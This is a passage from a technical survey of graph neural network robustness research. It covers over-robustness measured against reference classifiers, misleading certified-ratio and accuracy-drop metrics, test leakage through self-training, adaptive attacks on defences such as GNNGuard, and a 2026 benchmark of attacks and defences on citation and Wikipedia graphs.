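| Pubmed | 85.3 | 84.3 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 37.5 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.2 | 71.3 | 70.0 | – | – | – |

With few labels, predictions became even harder to change. For papers with one neighbour, the average number of added links needed to change the GCN's prediction was above 40 for the most robust class on all four datasets. On Pubmed, most predictions did not change even after all 128 links were added, so the true numbers are unknown. Adding LP again lowered the mean and median number of links needed and reduced the spread, with almost no change in accuracy.

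LP alone was close to chance in this setting, so its robustness there means little. Gosch and colleagues attribute the failure to the shortage of labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kipf and Welling reported 68.0% for label propagation on Cora, also with 20 labelled papers per subject. Few neighbours have a known label here, so the reduction from adding LP to the GCN must come from something other than known labels, probably the GCN's predictions for the neighbours, which the LP step also averages. A neighbour whose words resemble the target's may still get the right class from its own links.

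### Why over-robustness on real graphs remains a conjecture

None of these experiments measured over-robustness. Nobody knows how many links it takes to change a paper's correct class in Cora-ML, so nobody can tell how far a prediction's robustness exceeds that number. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust quarter of the GCN's predictions are over-robust and suggest that the model's vulnerability to attack comes from the least robust quarter.

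The synthetic graphs support the conjecture. At $K = 5$, where features alone nearly always identify the class, a node at its class centre with one neighbour from its own class changes class at the tenth link. The prediction for the median degree-1 paper in Cora-ML survived more links than that, although the paper's words are very unlikely to identify its class as reliably. On synthetic graphs with $K = 1.5$, where much of the GCN's robustness is excess, its predictions were also easier to change than on Cora-ML.

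With many labels, label propagation (LP) and the GNN are almost equally accurate, but LP changes its prediction much earlier as the graph is perturbed. The two models disagree on every graph between the point where LP changes its prediction and the point where the GNN does, so at least one of them must be wrong on each of these graphs. The comparison doesn't show which, because LP may change its prediction too soon.

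However, the right class could change later than the synthetic calculation suggests. Links to the other class all count equally in the synthetic model, but not necessarily in a real network. For example, a theory paper that reads like a paper on neural networks may lie on the border between the two subjects, which would make a link to it weaker evidence for theory than a link to a typical theory paper. The attack is designed to pick such borderline papers. Still, these links would have to be much weaker evidence for the original class to remain right after 40 of them are added to a paper that began with one link.

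The same uncertainty affects the benefit of LP. Gosch and colleagues regard the results with few labels as strong evidence that adding LP reduces over-robustness on real graphs. But they measured a reduction in robustness, and without a reference, some of that reduction could be a loss of legitimate robustness. Accuracy on clean papers can't rule this out. Their case is stronger because LP removed many of the most extreme counts, which are the hardest to defend as correct.

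## Classifiers that look robust because they are weak, unsure or ignore the graph

A prediction can survive an attack even if the model cannot resist attacks. The model may ignore the edges, or it may have memorized the clean graph's labels during training. It may also classify so poorly that it makes few correct predictions for an attacker to change. All of these raise conventional robustness scores, and each needs a different check.

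### Ignoring the edges

An MLP doesn't use the edges, so its accuracy is the same at every edge budget, and it overtakes a GNN once the attack is strong enough. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues measured an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora as 79.9% without an attack, 59.1% after a PR-BCD attack with a budget of 10% of the edges, and 44.1% with a budget of 25%. The MLP that Kipf and Welling tested on Cora had an accuracy of 55.1%, so it would overtake the GCN somewhere between those two budgets. This is only approximate because the two experiments used different test nodes. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes, Geisler and colleagues had to change only about 2% of the edges to lower GNNs to the accuracy of an MLP.

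If the attacker forged the edges and the original labels still hold, the MLP is the better choice at these budgets. But its lead doesn't show that it can tell harmful edges from harmless ones. Lower clean accuracy usually identifies a model that ignores the graph, as it does here. Where features are very informative, the accuracy gap may be small, and a more direct check is to delete all the edges and count how many predictions change, which is zero for an MLP.

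Some defences make a GNN behave more like an MLP. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. A statistical argument then yields a certificate, a guarantee that no attack within a given budget can change the outcome of the vote. In *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023), a parameter $\beta$ controls how much of the graph the copies keep. At $\beta = 0.999$ they keep very little, and the share of nodes with a correct and certified prediction hardly depends on the size of the attack, as would also be true of an MLP.

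### Remembering the clean graph

Ignoring the edges normally costs accuracy. In transductive tests, a model can avoid even this cost by using the stored training graph in place of the attacked one. Gosch and colleagues make the point with two short propositions. Let $f$ be any GNN and $\tilde f$ the same GNN with such a memory. Write $L$ for the error on the clean graph and $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the error under the worst attack within the budget, both counted against the original labels. By Proposition 1, the attack adds nothing to the original error:

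$$L(f) = L(\tilde f) = L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f)$$

Proposition 2 concerns adversarial training, which tries to minimize a model's error on graphs that an attacker modifies afresh at every training step. Since the attacker can leave the graph unchanged, no model's error under attack can be lower than its clean error. The GNN with the lowest clean error reaches that limit once it has a memory of the original graph, so it solves the training problem perfectly. But it would be useless on a graph that had really changed. If a paper gained ten real citations, the model would still classify the old version.

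Self-training, a common training method, comes close to such a defence by accident. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels for all the others. A second model then learns from both the known and the predicted labels. In a transductive test, the other nodes include the test nodes, and the first model predicts their labels from the clean graph. The second model has therefore already been trained on clean-graph predictions for the same nodes that are used to test it under attack.

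The adversarial training that Xu and colleagues proposed for GNNs in 2019 included self-training. To separate the effects of the two, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with self-training, with adversarial training, and with both. Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other GNNs, on Citeseer, and with a weaker training attack.

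They then showed how large the leak's effect can be by training GPRGNN on Cora with self-training against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains. GPRGNN is a GNN that computes class scores from each node's own features and learns how strongly to mix in the scores of nodes one, two or more steps away. The trained model's accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and between 80.6% and 81.7% under four attacks with the same budget.

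According to Gosch and colleagues, the model had learned to act like an MLP and had memorised which features go with which predicted label. The 82% accuracy also suggests memorisation, since Kipf and Welling's MLP reached only 55.1% on unfamiliar papers. Features alone can give 82% here because the second model was trained on these same papers, with labels from a GNN that used their links.

Inductive testing removes the advantage. The table gives accuracy on Cora in per cent under PR-BCD attacks.

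| Model | Test | No attack | 10% of edges | 25% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Inductive | 79.9 | 59.1 | 44.1 |
| GPRGNN | Inductive | 81.8 | 64.3 | 52.0 |
| GPRGNN, self-training | Inductive | 82.7 | 69.2 | 60.8 |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training | Inductive | 79.9 | 71.9 | 66.3 |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training | Transductive | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.6 |

The comparison between the last two rows isn't perfectly controlled, because the transductive model trained against a budget of 100% of the edges and the inductive one against 20%. In the inductive tests, the budget is also a percentage of the edges at the nodes under attack. Still, a model that loses 0.4 points in one kind of test and 13.6 in the other is not nearly immune to attacks.

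Self-training also helps in the inductive rows, where it can't leak the test answers. At a budget of 25%, it accounts for 8.8 of the 14.3 points between the ordinary GPRGNN and the fully trained one, probably because it gives the model many more labelled examples. That benefit is legitimate, but a paper would be wrong to credit the whole gain to adversarial training, so even an inductive evaluation needs a row for self-training alone.

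Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used transductive tests. Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which includes defended models, also uses the transductive setting for evasion attacks. These models may not memorise anything, but a transductive test would not reveal it if they did. Inductive tests have a different limitation, since an MLP that ignores edges passes them just as easily.

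### Learning to distrust the edges

A GNN can also start out using the graph and lose the habit during adversarial training. GPRGNN makes this visible, because its use of the graph depends on a short list of learned numbers. Its class scores are

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat A^k H\Big)$$

$H$ contains the scores that an MLP computes from each node's own features. Multiplying by $\hat A$ averages these scores over a node and its neighbours, with the same weights as in a GCN, and multiplying by $\hat A^k$ does this $k$ times. Softmax turns the result into scores that add up to one. If $\gamma_0$ is 1 and all the other weights are 0, the formula is an MLP. APPNP uses a similar sum but fixes the weights in advance, so training can't move it towards an MLP in this way.

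Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against an attacker with a global budget and no limit per node. On Karate Club, a small social network, the learned mixing made almost no use of the links. On Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed, the weights for zero and two steps stood out, and to a lesser extent the weight for four steps, while those for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Two steps can lead from a node to its neighbour and back, so the even terms mostly return a node's own information to it. Training without a limit per node produced a model that accentuates differences between linked nodes, whereas ordinary training produced one that smooths them out.

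Adversarial training can teach a model to ignore the graph if the attack budget has no limit per node. The attacker can then replace a node's entire neighbourhood during training, while the node's label stays the same. From many such examples, the model learns that neighbours are poor evidence of a node's class. If the attack has changed the correct class of some of these nodes, training on their old labels directly teaches over-robustness. With a limit per node, GPRGNN continued to use the graph's structure.

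Real networks give less clear evidence than the Karate Club picture that the model ignores the edges completely. In the table above, the adversarially trained GPRGNN loses 13.6 points under the stronger attack, whereas a model that ignored the edges would lose nothing. Results with randomised smoothing point the other way. Gosch and colleagues made altered copies of the graph by dropping each real edge with probability 60% and adding each missing one with probability 1%. On Cora, a paper in such a copy keeps fewer than two of its neighbours on average and gains roughly 25 random ones.

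The GCN's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 30.9% under this noise. The GPRGNN trained without a limit per node still reached 76.4%, and for 74.5% of the test papers its prediction was correct and could not be changed by adding any four edges. A model this accurate with almost no usable neighbourhood must base most of its predictions on the features. It seems to rely only weakly on the edges, though a well-chosen attack can still exploit that reliance.

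This GPRGNN's clean accuracy of 79.9% would hardly have raised suspicion, since it matches the GCN's and is only two points below that of the ordinarily trained GPRGNN. Inspecting the learned weights reveals more, and deleting the edges serves the same purpose for models whose weights can't be read this way. The clearest test would be to measure the over-robust share of adversarially trained models on synthetic graphs. Gosch and colleagues included synthetic graphs with known probabilities, in which linked nodes usually belong to different classes, but they scored the models against the original labels.

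### Confidence, margin and sensitivity

Weak classifiers can look very robust even when they are unsure of their answers, because robustness does not depend on the classification margin alone. Ngo and colleagues describe nodes with a small or negative margin as more susceptible to attack. Geisler and colleagues go further in the theory behind their attacks, assuming for simplicity that the number of edges needed to change a prediction depends only on the margin. Under that assumption, a model that is unsure of its answers would look fragile.

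Consider the margin in raw scores, before the final step makes them add up to one. If the margin is $m$ and every hostile edge lowers it by $s$, the prediction survives $n$ edges as long as

$$n\,s < m$$

A less confident classifier can withstand more edge changes if each change shifts its margin by less. With a margin of 0.1 and a shift of 0.005 per edge, a classifier's prediction stays the same through 19 edge changes. With a margin of 2 and a shift of 0.8, it stays the same through only two. If there are two classes, these margins correspond to probabilities of 52% and 88% for the predicted class. An MLP ignores the graph, so the shift is zero and no number of edge changes can alter its prediction if the margin is positive.

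The Bayes classifier on the synthetic graphs follows the same formula. Its margin is the log-odds and its shift is 1.44 per hostile edge, and the ratio of the two gives the semantic boundary. A model is over-robust at a node if its own ratio of margin to shift exceeds that boundary. This can happen at low or high confidence.

Within one model, an edge shifts the margins of nodes of similar degree by broadly similar amounts, so a small margin is a fair warning that a node's prediction is easy to change. The size of that shift can differ by any factor between two models, so margins alone don't show which model is more robust.

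The formula assumes that every edge has the same effect, which isn't true of averaging. In the one-feature example from the previous section, the average starts at 0.75, and the first added neighbour at 0.2 lowers it by 0.18. Dividing 0.75 by 0.18 suggests that the prediction will change at the fifth edge. But the second added neighbour lowers the average by only 0.09 and the third by 0.06, and the average never falls below 0.2. A test that extrapolates from the first edge would therefore miss the over-robustness.

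Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, use the one-edge version of this calculation. To predict whether changing an edge will alter a node's label, they add the estimated shift to the gap between the two highest scores and check whether the result is still positive. Unusually, they change edges at the target node to attack the GNN's confidence while keeping the node's label the same.

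In a comparison of 100 attempts, their attack succeeded every time and reduced the model's confidence by 36 percentage points on average. A simpler attack reduced it by 29 points and failed in 24 attempts. It often stopped before changing any edges, mainly at predictions with a confidence of around 55%, where changing one edge can be enough to flip the label. So within a single model, predictions made with low confidence were fragile.

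The same experiment shows that an unchanged label reveals little about changes in confidence. A robustness test that records only labels treats a prediction whose confidence has dropped from 95% to 59% the same as one whose confidence hasn't changed. The over-robust shares that Gosch and colleagues measured have this limitation too. When two hostile links give the new class a probability of 58%, a GNN that still favours the old class at 51% is much less wrong than one that favours it at 99%, but both count as over-robust.

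GNNs' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy, and Dang and colleagues list several methods for correcting it. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides all raw scores by one number. Suppose a two-class model has raw scores of 1.0 and 0.9 for a paper, which gives a confidence of 52%. Dividing both by 1/30 gives scores of 30 and 27, which raises the confidence to 95%. Rescaling doesn't change which score is higher, on this graph or any graph an attacker could produce, so the two versions of the model have exactly the same adversarial and over-robust examples. Low confidence therefore can't itself make a model robust.

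Rescaling can still change what an attack finds. Many attacks follow the gradient of a loss, and rescaling can make that loss flat. Geisler and colleagues recommend a loss based on the hyperbolic tangent of the raw margin, whose slope is $1 - \tanh^2(m)$. At a margin of 0.5, the slope is 0.79. Multiplying all scores by 20 raises the margin to 10, where the slope computed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is exactly zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow and leaves the node alone, although the same edges would still change its class. Dividing the scores by a large number can also weaken attacks that take steps in proportion to the gradient, because they may barely move.

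This calculation is about the formula, while the experiments of Geisler and colleagues address a different problem, how an attacker should divide one budget among many nodes. They do show that choosing a better loss could double the strength of the attack. Another popular loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, doesn't prioritise nodes close to the decision boundary, and in the worst case the attack uses its whole budget on confident nodes without changing any predictions.

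A tester can detect this kind of apparent robustness by rescaling the raw scores and repeating the attack. Rescaling does not change the model's decisions, so any change in measured robustness comes from the attack. Attacks that choose edges without a gradient, such as the $\ell_2$-weak attack, avoid the problem.

Training for robustness needn't lower confidence either. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), which deals with changes to features, adds a penalty that disappears once a node is robust by a chosen margin. The usual training loss still rewards confident correct answers.

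### Scores that reward weakness

Even a sound attack can produce a misleading ranking if the score leaves out whether predictions are correct. The certified ratio is the share of nodes whose prediction provably stays the same within the budget. Certified accuracy also requires the prediction to be correct.

Suppose one model classifies 80 of 100 papers correctly, and a certificate covers 50 of the correct predictions and 5 of the errors. The model's certified ratio is 55% and its certified accuracy is 50%. A second model classifies only 40 papers correctly, but its predictions never change, so its certified ratio is 100% and its certified accuracy is 40%. The two scores therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

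Much of the work on certificates reports the ratio. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses it to evaluate certificates for many nodes that share one attacked graph. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) defines a classifier's robustness on a graph as the proportion of robust nodes, whether or not they are classified correctly. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) reports the ratio for all test nodes, but Gosch and colleagues used its smoothing method to report certified accuracy.

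The certified ratio is a reasonable way to compare certificates on one model, because the model's errors stay the same and a higher ratio means a tighter proof. It causes problems when researchers use it to compare models. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), which studies attackers who change training labels, lists the certified ratios of other architectures as differences from a GCN's. A positive difference could mean more stable correct predictions or more stable errors.

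In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) present a tool that determines exactly whether any permitted change of edges alters a prediction. They tested whether deleting edges could change the class that a four-layer GNN predicted for each paper in Cora, whether or not that class was correct. No deletion changed the prediction for 1,447 of the 2,708 papers, while deleting a single edge was enough for 580. In their directed version of Cora, a paper has only two incoming edges on average, and one with none counts as robust automatically because there is nothing to delete. These counts show that the tool is fast and complete, but the fact that more than half of the papers are "robust" is weak evidence of how good the classifier is.

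Reporting accuracy next to the ratio removes most of the ambiguity. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019), the first work to certify GNNs against edge changes, reported both for its training method, which increased predictive accuracy as well as the number of certified nodes.

The drop in accuracy under attack has a similar weakness, because a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose. Geisler and colleagues tested defences on Cora-ML against changes to 10% of the edges. Under a greedy gradient attack, SVD GCN, which simplifies the graph before classifying it, fell 3.0 points, from 78.1% to 75.1%. Soft Median PPRGo, which gives less weight to neighbours that differ greatly from the rest, fell 4.3 points, from 82.1% to 77.8%, but was still the more accurate model after the attack. Under the PR-BCD attack, SVD GCN had the larger drop, at 5.7 points compared with 5.1 for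 Soft Median PPRGo.

Drops in accuracy can be compared directly when the models have the same accuracy before the attack, because the difference between the drops then equals the difference in accuracy under attack. In the inductive experiments of Gosch and colleagues, an ordinary GCN and a GPRGNN with adversarial training both classified 82.5% of the test papers in Cora-ML correctly. A PR-BCD attack on 25% of the edges reduced the GCN's accuracy to 38.0% and the GPRGNN's to 69.0%.

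Attack success rates can mislead in the same way. Ngo and colleagues attack only nodes that the model classifies correctly, which makes sense for studying attacks. But a model with 50% accuracy and one with 90% accuracy are then tested on different sets of nodes, and the success rate doesn't show how many nodes each had already misclassified.

A calibration score can also make a weak model look robust. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Dang and colleagues consider an ideal attack that lowers the confidence of every prediction to $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, without changing any label. The error is then the accuracy minus $1/C$. With Cora's seven classes, a model that is right 82% of the time gets an error of 0.68, while a random guesser gets zero. They conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable to such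 attacks. The formula supports this only in the sense that a random guesser's accuracy is already $1/C$, so the attack doesn't make its confidence too low.

Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions, but it doesn't detect over-robustness, because "correct" still refers to the label on the clean graph. For 74.5% of test papers, the GPRGNN from the smoothing experiment made a correct prediction that adding any four edges could not change. On synthetic graphs with $K = 1.5$, four added edges can change the right class of 58.1% of nodes. If Cora behaved like those graphs, at least 32.6% of its nodes would be in both groups, and for each of them the certificate would guarantee a wrong prediction on some attacked graph. This is not an estimate of over-robustness on Cora, which has seven classes and different features, but it does show that a model can have both high certified accuracy and widespread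 over-robustness, and that only a reference classifier can reveal the over-robustness.

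## How the choice of attack and test nodes changes robustness rankings

Most of the over-robust shares given so far come from the $\ell_2$-weak attack, which links a node to similar-looking nodes of the other class. Gosch and colleagues measured much smaller shares for the same models under other attacks. The table gives their results in per cent at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree.

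| Model | $\ell_2$-weak | DICE | SGA | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3 | 29.2 | 16.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| SGC | 29.6 | 28.9 | 8.4 | 4.6 | – |
| APPNP | 30.1 | 27.8 | 18.5 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| GATv2 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 29.9 | 28.5 | 17.7 | – |
| LP | 13.7 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 | – |
| GCN+LP | 20.9 | 20.0 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| MLP | 35.6 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 26.4 | – |

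DICE adds links to random nodes of the other class. SGA and Nettack optimise their links against a simplified GCN, while GR-BCD optimises them against the model under test. GR-BCD needs a gradient with respect to the edges, so it was not run on every model.

### Why a strong attack finds less over-robustness

The test counts edge changes at a node until the model's prediction changes. If a damaging edge flips the prediction early, the test never reaches the graphs in which the node's correct class has changed.

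The one-feature classifier from the section on low-degree nodes averages the features of a node and its neighbours. Suppose the target has three neighbours from its own class, and all four nodes have the feature 0.75. With $K = 1.5$, the right class changes at the fourth link to the other class. If the attacker adds neighbours with feature −2, the average turns negative at the second link and the prediction changes. If the attacker adds neighbours with feature 0.2, the prediction stays the same for the whole budget of five links. The over-robust share at this node is therefore zero under the first attack and 2/5 under the second.

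Both tests use the same classifier, and that classifier is over-robust at this node whichever test is used. The GCN's 7.6% under GR-BCD therefore means only that little of the robustness measured with that attack is excess. The GCN may still often keep its prediction when a node's true class changes.

Nettack's figures are also low because its surrogate is weak at low $K$, so it wastes some edits. At this $K$ and budget, its full set of edits changed the correct class of 42.9% of nodes, compared with 60.0% for the $\ell_2$-weak attack. Less over-robustness is therefore possible, and even the MLP's share falls to 26.4%. The GCN's share is 85% of the MLP's under $\ell_2$-weak, 46% under SGA and 43% under Nettack, so SGA and Nettack are closer than the raw figures suggest.

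A model's measured over-robustness also depends on how closely the model resembles the attack's surrogate. Under SGA, the over-robust share is 8.4% for SGC, which is almost the same model as the surrogate, and 28.5% for GraphSAGE, which handles a node's own features differently. Under Nettack at $K = 1.5$, the share is 2.4% for the GCN and 13.8% for GATv2, so GATv2 looks nearly six times as over-robust. The shares are 1.4% and 4.5% under GR-BCD, which attacks each model directly, and 19.8% and 21.2% under $\ell_2$-weak. Differences in over-robust share between models can therefore partly reflect how well the attack suits each model.

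### When the correction reverses the order

Conventional robustness and semantics-aware robustness are linked by the over-robust share:

$$R(f,g) = R(f)\,(1 - R^{\text{over}})$$

If all models had the same share, the correction would lower every score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. Under DICE at $K = 0.5$, the correction multiplies the GCN's conventional score by 0.708 and LP's by 0.866. LP therefore ranks above the GCN after correction if its conventional score is more than 82% of the GCN's. For example, conventional scores of 0.80 for the GCN and 0.70 for LP would become 0.57 and 0.61.

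In the experiment, LP was by far the least robust method under DICE at every $K$ when measured by conventional robustness. By semantics-aware robustness, it was the most robust for $K \leq 0.5$ and still competitive at $K = 1$. The conventional measure had counted LP's changed predictions as failures even when the correct class had also changed.

Rankings also shifted under SGA. The $\ell_2$-strong attack, which links a node to nodes of the other class with very different features, gave results similar to DICE's, except that it hurt SGC and the GCN far more. These two models average over neighbours most directly, so unusual neighbours probably affect them most. At low $K$, the conventional scores from this attack were nearly the same for all models.

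The correction mattered less under Nettack and GR-BCD. Under Nettack, it only swapped models whose semantics-aware scores were already very close. Under GR-BCD, the corrected and uncorrected scores looked much alike, although the corrected ones showed a slightly larger benefit from adding LP. The range of over-robust shares limits how much the rankings can change. Among the models tested with GR-BCD at $K = 0.5$, the share ranges from 1.9% to 13.1%, so two models can only change places if their conventional scores are within about 11% of each other. At $K = 1.5$, the scores must be within about 4%.

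Gosch and colleagues conclude that conventional robustness is a good proxy if the attack is strong and adaptive. This is useful for real graphs, where no reference classifier exists. But GR-BCD results are missing for the MLP and for LP, the model that moved from last place to first under DICE.

A more serious limitation is that all the GNNs in the experiment were undefended, so strong attacks quickly changed their predictions. At $K = 2$, the over-robust share under Nettack was 0.8% for the GCN but 19.2% for the MLP, whose predictions Nettack can't change. A defence that withstood Nettack would move a GNN's share from the GCN's figure towards the MLP's. The proxy may therefore work worst for the models that robustness researchers are trying to build. Gosch and colleagues ask what kind of robustness existing defences improve, but they did not test any.

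### Which models lead on both kinds of robustness

The harmonic mean $F$ combines the legitimate share of a model's robustness with its adversarial score. The same three models, none of them a GNN, ranked highest whether the adversarial score came from Nettack, DICE, SGA or $\ell_2$-strong, with the over-robust share always taken from $\ell_2$-weak. They were LP, the MLP followed by LP, and the MLP alone, and their order depended on how informative the features were.

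The $\ell_2$-weak shares make this hard to avoid. At $K = 0.5$, a GCN with a perfect adversarial score of 1 would reach only

$$F = \frac{2 \times 0.697 \times 1}{0.697 + 1} \approx 0.82$$

LP gets the same result with an adversarial score of 0.78, because a larger part of its robustness is legitimate.

The MLP is among the leaders, but $F$ doesn't include accuracy, so a poor classifier can score well. No edge change alters the MLP's predictions, so its adversarial score is 1 at the nodes it classifies correctly. At $K = 0.5$, its over-robust share is 35.6%, which gives an $F$ of 0.78 even though its accuracy is 57.2%. At $K = 5$, its $F$ is 0.99 and its accuracy is 99.0%, so its high rank there is justified.

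For $K \leq 3$, MLP+LP had the highest adversarial score under Nettack and SGA, excluding the trivially robust MLP. It was also far more accurate than the GCN at $K = 0.5$. It combines the MLP, which ignores edges, with LP, which ignores features, and on these graphs that worked better than learning to combine edges and features. Like LP alone, it benefits from the fully labelled training graphs.

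### Defences under adaptive attack

On real graphs, the choice of attack can change how models rank for robustness, even without correction for changed classes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (NeurIPS 2022) re-tested seven popular defences that their designers had almost always evaluated with non-adaptive attacks. Some of these defences clean up the graph before classification, while others change the GNN's architecture or training.

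The team tailored its attacks to each defence's mechanism. For example, if a defence deletes links between papers that share too few words, an adaptive attacker can use the whole budget on links that the defence keeps. A non-adaptive attacker wastes part of the budget on links that the defence deletes, and the predictions it fails to change then count as robustness.

The adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN, although their designers had presented them as improvements on it. The team also published the perturbed graphs from these attacks as a quick first test for new models. A model that fails this test is fragile, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it, because the published graphs were designed to attack other defences.

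Part of the 40% is probably adversarial examples that the earlier attacks missed, and another part may be over-robustness that no longer appears in the score. Separating the two requires a reference classifier.

### The MLP as a baseline

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* uses the accuracy of an MLP as the zero point of its robustness score, which summarises a model's accuracy over a range of attack budgets. Once a GNN's accuracy falls below the MLP's, its user would do better to discard the edges, so robustness at larger budgets has little practical value.

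With the MLP baseline, accuracy above chance isn't enough to count as a success. But the baseline doesn't detect over-robustness. On the synthetic graphs with $K = 1.5$, GraphSAGE was far more accurate than an MLP, yet it reacted almost as little when a node's class changed.

Testers can also use an MLP, which ignores edges, to check the test itself. If the MLP scores highest when evaluated alongside the defences, the score rewards insensitivity to edges and can't be used alone to rank them.

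### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues argue that published attacks and defences are hard to compare because every paper uses its own set-up. Their examples include GOttack, a 2025 attack that speeds up Nettack's search by considering only nodes with certain structural roles. Its designers used fixed model settings and did not repeat their experiments on different random splits of the data.

The benchmark covers seven attacks and six datasets. The abstract mentions eight defences, but the results list nine. Three datasets are citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), and two are networks of Wikipedia pages (Squirrel and Chameleon) in which linked pages mostly belong to different classes. The sixth is ogbn-arxiv, on which only three of the attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. Experiments on the other five datasets each use five random splits, with three training runs per split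 and budgets of one to five edges. The team tested both evasion and poisoning attacks.

Of the 453,461 training runs in total, 354,501 were for model selection, the search for the settings that work best on validation data. Many earlier studies skipped this step and attacked a model with fixed settings. Ngo and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that model selection changed misclassification rates by 5.2 percentage points on average, with individual changes ranging from −16.4 to +19.1. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally more vulnerable than the fixed ones. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made models more robust, especially GraphSAGE.

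The choice of test nodes had an even larger average effect. Most earlier work follows the 2018 Nettack study and attacks 40 nodes, made up of the ten with the highest classification margins, the ten with the lowest and twenty chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues attack 50 correctly classified nodes per run, ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and ten chosen at random. Including degree as a criterion lowered attack success by 9.8 points on average and by 15.0 on Pubmed. It also changed how the attacks ranked. For poisoning attacks on a GCN, Nettack's average rank moved by 1.7 places, and that of PGD, a gradient-based attack, moved by 1.5 places in the other direction.

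The mix of test nodes also affects how much over-robustness can distort the result. The benchmark's averages include both the ten highest-degree nodes and the ten lowest-degree nodes. Changing a few edges is far more likely to change the correct class of a low-degree node, so an unchanged prediction is probably correct for the high-degree nodes but may well be an over-robust error for the low-degree ones.

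The ranking of attacks differed between types of graph. On the citation networks, Nettack was the strongest attack on undefended models, with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven. On the Wikipedia networks it came sixth, with an average rank of 5.48. $L^1$D-RND, a naive attack added as a baseline, rose from last place on the citation networks to second on the Wikipedia networks. It randomly selects whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours.

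GraphSAGE was the most resilient undefended model on the citation networks. In the evasion setting, Nettack misled it at 44.8% of the test nodes on average, compared with 48.5% for GIN, the next most resilient. The synthetic results suggest two other possible reasons for this lead. Nettack optimises its edges against a simplified GCN, which is a poor match for GraphSAGE, and GraphSAGE had the highest over-robust share of the six GNNs under Nettack at $K = 0.5$. The lead may reflect real robustness, but this test can't separate that from either effect.

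### What the results for GNNGuard can show

GNNGuard was the most successful defence on the citation networks. It gives little or no weight to links between dissimilar nodes. With a budget of one edge, the attacks misled it at an average of 5.0% of test nodes under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. With five edges, the average over both settings was 17.6%. For RobustGCN, the weakest defence, the corresponding averages were 28.8% with one edge and 55.6% with five.

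Ngo and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. They assume that neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method, which is reasonable for some real attackers. The figures for GNNGuard measure how it performs against such attackers, but they don't estimate its worst case.

The benchmark's own results suggest that the worst case is higher. The table gives misclassification rates in per cent for one-edge evasion attacks.

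| Attack | GCN, Cora | GNNGuard, Cora | GCN, Pubmed | GNNGuard, Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L^1$D-RND | 13.2 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 33.7 | 2.9 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 6.8 | 34.1 | 2.5 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 8.4 | 34.3 | 3.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 8.4 | 35.9 | 3.1 |

Against an undefended GCN on Pubmed, the six optimised attacks were about three times as effective as the naive one. Against GNNGuard, all six did worse than the naive attack. The results varied considerably between runs, and at larger budgets PR-BCD was usually the strongest attack on GNNGuard on Pubmed. Still, an optimised attack that does worse than a partly random one can't be close to the best possible attack. GNNGuard seems good at removing the kind of link these attacks choose, which is a narrower ability than resisting any change of one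 edge. Against GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the graph, the naive attack was the best of the seven in 26 of 30 settings.

Ngo and colleagues ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD against only two other defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and describe the differences from the non-adaptive version as marginal. On Cora with two edges, however, the non-adaptive version misled RobustGCN at 58.0% of nodes and the adaptive one at 49.3%. A well-optimised adaptive attack should do at least as well as a non-adaptive one, because an attacker who knows the model can always use the edges that the non-adaptive attack would choose. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how much a good adaptive attack would gain, and none for GNNGuard, which it did not include.

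The figures also can't distinguish a model that resists an attack from one that ignores the graph. An MLP doesn't use edges, so it would get a perfect 0% in every evasion test. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted all the edges, which left it with only each node's own features, and its misclassification rate was zero for every attack and budget. Ngo and colleagues rightly treat this as a breakdown of the defence.

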